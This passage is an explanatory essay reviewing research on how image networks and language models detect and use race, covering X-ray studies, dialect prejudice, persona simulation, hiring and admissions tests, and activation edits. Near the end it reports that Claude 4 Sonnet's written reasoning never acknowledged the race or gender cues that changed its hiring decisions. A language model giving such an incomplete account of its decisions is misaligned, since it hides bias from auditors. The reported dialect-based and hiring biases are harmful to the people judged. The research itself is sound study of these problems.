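The networks still predicted race well after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide bone, and they usually did so when given only a ninth of each picture. One filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell it was an X-ray, yet the networks still predicted race.

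In their summary, Gichoya and colleagues rule out proxies as the explanation. Later they allow that a combination of features might explain part of the result, which seems the safer conclusion because weak cues add up. Suppose a network can use n independent cues, and that on each one the averages for two groups are d standard deviations apart. If each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best combination has:

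AUC = Φ(d × √(n/2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With d = 0.4, one cue gives an AUC of 0.61, about as good as the recorded diagnoses, and fifty such cues give 0.98. The researchers tested a few characteristics together, but an X-ray could contain many more that nobody has measured.

This is also why accurate prediction doesn't reveal an essence. No cue has to be present in every member of one group and absent from everyone else. Some cues may reflect ancestry, and others may reflect diet, work, medical care or the settings of the X-ray machine. The invented lender could guess group membership from region better than chance, but nobody would conclude that living in the south is inborn. Even vital signs contain such information, as Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?*

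Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct. Their networks learned to predict which of the racial categories offered by hospitals patients chose for themselves. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the datasets differed in how they recorded them.

Some of the cues may come from how hospitals take the images. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. Its analysis attributed race prediction to differences in how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the program's first answer scored only 47% on a test with known differences. Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from the same equipment or hospital location.

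Some kinds of image reveal race less readily. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and their predictions of race were even worse at other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

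### Seeing race and using it

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that a network can contain information about race without using it to make a diagnosis. This distinction matters because American regulators had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

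Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs that read chest X-rays were more likely to miss illness in Black and female patients. They suggest that such programs "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. This is plausible, but their own experiments tested only whether networks could recognise race, not whether they diagnosed some racial groups less accurately.

One way to investigate is to test how easily a network trained for a medical task can learn to predict race. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained from the start to predict race from mammograms had an AUC of 0.95, while networks first trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race reached 0.79 to 0.83. It made little difference whether the density networks' training data varied by race. The density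 networks seem to have kept less racial information than the network trained to predict race, but the results don't show whether they used any of it to measure density.

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) tests more directly whether models use race or sex. The researchers built training sets for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and varied how imbalanced the sets were by race or sex. They found that networks could learn shortcuts, relying on features associated with race or sex instead of signs of the disease. Because the researchers created the imbalance themselves, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in hospitals.

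Gichoya and colleagues found racial information almost everywhere they looked in medical images, so they doubted that anyone could remove it. But a developer may not need to remove all of it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs. The cropping reduced the networks' use of racial shortcuts without making their diagnoses less accurate.

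### Dialect and character

Language models also respond to race even when the text doesn't mention it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted for language models an experiment in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standardized American English translation, and another 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect.

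The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared how likely a model was to continue with various adjectives. The tweets in each translated pair had the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference. They tested 12 models, the newest being a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

When a prompt named African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained African American English but didn't name the group, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the adjectives associated with the dialect best matched the stereotypes that Americans had reported in a 1933 study.

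In their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the researchers also asked models to decide imaginary trials in which a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. In murder cases, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

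The researchers also ran the test on Appalachian English and on text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of dialects or misspellings doesn't adequately explain the stereotypes. But no court would decide a murder case from one tweet, so the percentages are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in practice. They also come from models that are now several generations old.

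The study illustrates why a model's descriptions of a group don't establish how it treats people. GPT-3.5 had extra training in which people rated its answers. It described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor did, but its associations with the dialect did not change significantly. An auditor who only asked it about African Americans would have missed the problem.

This is strong evidence that the models stereotype but only weak evidence of essentialism. They linked a way of speaking to laziness or aggression, but the researchers didn't test whether the models treated those traits as inborn. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the associations came from training text, which includes parodies of African American English.

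### Standing in for survey respondents

Some companies and researchers now use language models in place of people in surveys and product tests, telling a model to answer as a member of a group, such as a Black woman or someone with impaired vision. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared such answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities in the United States. They tested four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023 and collected 100 answers for each identity from each source.

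The researchers first tested whether the models sounded more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Six measures of similarity for each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. When asked what life is like for the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

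In one answer about immigration, a model playing someone with impaired vision generated the statement that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Few sighted people have observed those nuances either, so the answer brought the disability into a question that had little to do with it.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well not be blind. Prompting the model with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though differences remained.

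They also found that the models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. They call this flattening. They sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and GPT-4's 100 answers typically covered only three. Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

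Flattening resembles the part of essentialism that holds that members of a group are all alike. But it affected white men as well as Black women, and the researchers trace it to training that rewards the most likely answer. In a separate test, prompts with no identity generally produced the narrowest range of answers. The models therefore probably flatten most things, including social groups. This can still do more harm to groups that people already stereotype, for instance when every answer a model gives as a "non-binary person" is about the same difficulty with pronouns.

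The researchers' third concern is essentialism. They argue that asking a model to answer "as a Black woman" to get more varied ideas already treats race and gender as the source of the variation. They tested alternatives such as made-up personal histories, personality types and star signs. On every model, at least one alternative gave as wide a range of answers as the demographic labels. They also noticed that GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a white man.

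This makes a good case against using demographic labels merely to add variety. It is less convincing evidence that the models themselves essentialize, because they were prompted to speak from a group's perspective, and a human actor given the same instruction might also exaggerate.

### Hiring decisions

Researchers can test how a language model treats applicants by changing the name on a résumé, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human employers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with models from several companies, telling them not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models showed almost no gap between groups.

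They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. In three leading models, the gaps remained much the same after the researchers deleted language about diversity from the company description.

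Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When leading models could answer only yes or no, adding information about the company Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, and returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. An auditor who tested only one version of the prompt could easily have cleared a model that discriminated under another. The researchers usually left out detailed job descriptions, so their tests were still simpler than real hiring.

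The bias in this study runs in the opposite direction to the dialect results. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But we can't predict how a model will respond to African American English from its response to a distinctively Black name.

In Nguyen and Tan (2025), *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, the bias changes direction within a single model. They gave Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, invented university applications with random grades, activities and recommendation letters. Some applications included a name that suggested a race, and others stated the race without giving a name. Gemma's admission rates were:

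| Cue | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| Race stated | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% |

When names signaled race, Gemma admitted white applicants most often, but when the application stated their race, it admitted them least often by a wide margin. If its decisions depended on one stable idea of what white people are like, the two rows should look more alike. Gemma is far smaller than the models companies normally use for such decisions, so larger ones may be more consistent.

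### Is there a direction for race?

Researchers can also look inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in this space that separates text about Black people from text about white people, and another that separates text about men from text about women.

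For each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction u of length 1. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. To neutralize race when the model reads a new résumé with activations v, they replaced v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far the résumé lies along the direction. If one group averages 6 and the other 2, the midpoint is 4. Résumés at 5 and 1 would both move to 4, and their components at right angles to the direction would stay the same.

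This edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two of the four edited models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The researchers' method would produce a direction for any two sets of text, even text about people born on odd and even days, so finding one for race doesn't show that the model treats race as an essence. The direction also has two ends because the researchers compared two groups. We therefore can't learn from it whether the model represents race as a single scale, or where multiracial people would fall.

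The direction also works on cues that Karvonen and Marks didn't use to find it. They derived it from a separate set of invented scenarios, then tested it on résumés with no names. Some résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too. This suggests that the direction captures something that names and colleges have in common, so it probably isn't just an artefact of one dataset.

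Nguyen and Tan found less unity. They searched for a subspace, a set of many directions, that Gemma used to represent race. To test it, they replaced the part of one applicant's activations that lay in the subspace with another applicant's, and checked whether the decision changed as it would have if they had swapped the names. This is a practical version of the consistency test that Mossé and colleagues apply to race. The decision changed as expected in up to 85% of cases, which is close to full consistency but short of it.

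The best subspace for reducing bias had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of those in the layer. Replacing each applicant's values there with the average across races cut one measure of bias in admissions by more than half. Editing the same subspace also reduced bias in hiring decisions. But when the researchers presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the application stated the applicant's race, the edit worked no better than averaging all the activations in the layer.

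The two studies used different models and methods, so we can't say which better describes language models in general. Together, their results best fit the view that these directions summarize cues. A model combines a name, a college and perhaps other details into a signal that affects its decision, and how it does this can depend on the format of the text.

This resembles the "placeholder" in psychological essentialism in one respect, because the model infers something unstated from surface features and uses it to make further judgements. But neither experiment suggests that the signal represents something inborn or permanent. A better test would adapt the switched-at-birth question that psychologists ask children. Researchers could see whether a model predicts a switched child's language, character or abilities from the birth parents or from the family that raised the child. They could then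 check whether editing the direction changes the prediction.

### When a model should notice differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that training a model to treat all groups identically, as a developer worried about stereotypes might do, is often a mistake. Such a model would get the law wrong in their examples, where a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

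"Fairness through Difference Awareness" reviews 37 existing tests of fairness in language models and finds that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them while ignoring group differences. The paper adds 16,000 multiple-choice questions. For half of them, the right answer names one of two groups, and for the other half, it is that the groups should be treated alike.

Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model chooses the correct group. Contextual awareness measures whether it keeps such answers for the right occasions:

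difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where a difference between groups matters, A counts the times the model names the correct group, B the times it names the wrong one, and C the times it answers that there is no difference. On questions where the groups should be treated alike, D and E count the times it names either group.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. On questions where a difference matters, it names the right group 600 times, the wrong one 100 times and neither 300 times. On questions where no difference matters, it still names a group 200 times. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of 0.

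The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

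Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that recognizing differences between groups can encourage essentialism if a model does so in the wrong situation. But many of their factual questions specify a place and a date, such as which groups were overrepresented in an American occupation in 2020, so someone can answer correctly without assuming that the difference is natural or will last. A model that denied the difference would be less useful to anyone trying to find out whether discrimination had caused it.

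Half of the researchers' tests depend on values instead of facts. One is about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and another is about whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit Black or white Americans. People who disagree with the researchers about cultural appropriation or affirmative action would grade some answers differently. The researchers therefore advise against averaging results across the tests and let users choose the tests that reflect their own values.

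The tests measure what a model writes about groups, so a high score wouldn't show that it treats job applicants fairly. Equal interview rates also wouldn't show that it can identify when the law allows an employer to consider religion.

### Language models as detectors of bias

Some organizations hope to use language models to find bias in text or in other models' decisions. One approach is to have a model read the reasons given for each decision. Karvonen and Marks tried this on the explanations models wrote for their own hiring decisions. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender, even where interview rates differed significantly.

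Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points in one test. In a closer analysis, its decision on 63 résumés changed when the researchers changed only the race or gender cue, but its written reasoning never acknowledged this. An auditor would need to compare such pairs of résumés, or have statistics on many decisions, to find the bias.

People from different groups may disagree about whether a message is offensive. To try to capture that disagreement, a company might ask a model to label messages once "as a Black person" and again "as a white person". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried a version of this with three messages, one of them vulgar, one in African American English and one hostile to Black people. The identity in the prompt made little difference to the models' answers. But the human participants' answers also varied little by race, so the test couldn't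 show whether models would reproduce a real disagreement.

In two of the tests by Wang, Phan and colleagues, a model has to choose the more harmful of two statements. One pair contains the same insulting joke about borrowing money for food, with one version about Africans and the other about Europeans. The correct answer is the version about Africans, which assumes that a remark does more harm when it matches an existing stereotype. Many people would agree, but the test only checks whether the model's answers follow that principle. It can't show how well the model predicts the judgements of Africans or Europeans.

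Instructions to avoid bias could make a model worse at this job. They lowered difference awareness most on questions about values, which include those about harmful statements. If a moderator told a model to ignore race, it might rate the two versions of the joke as equally harmful.
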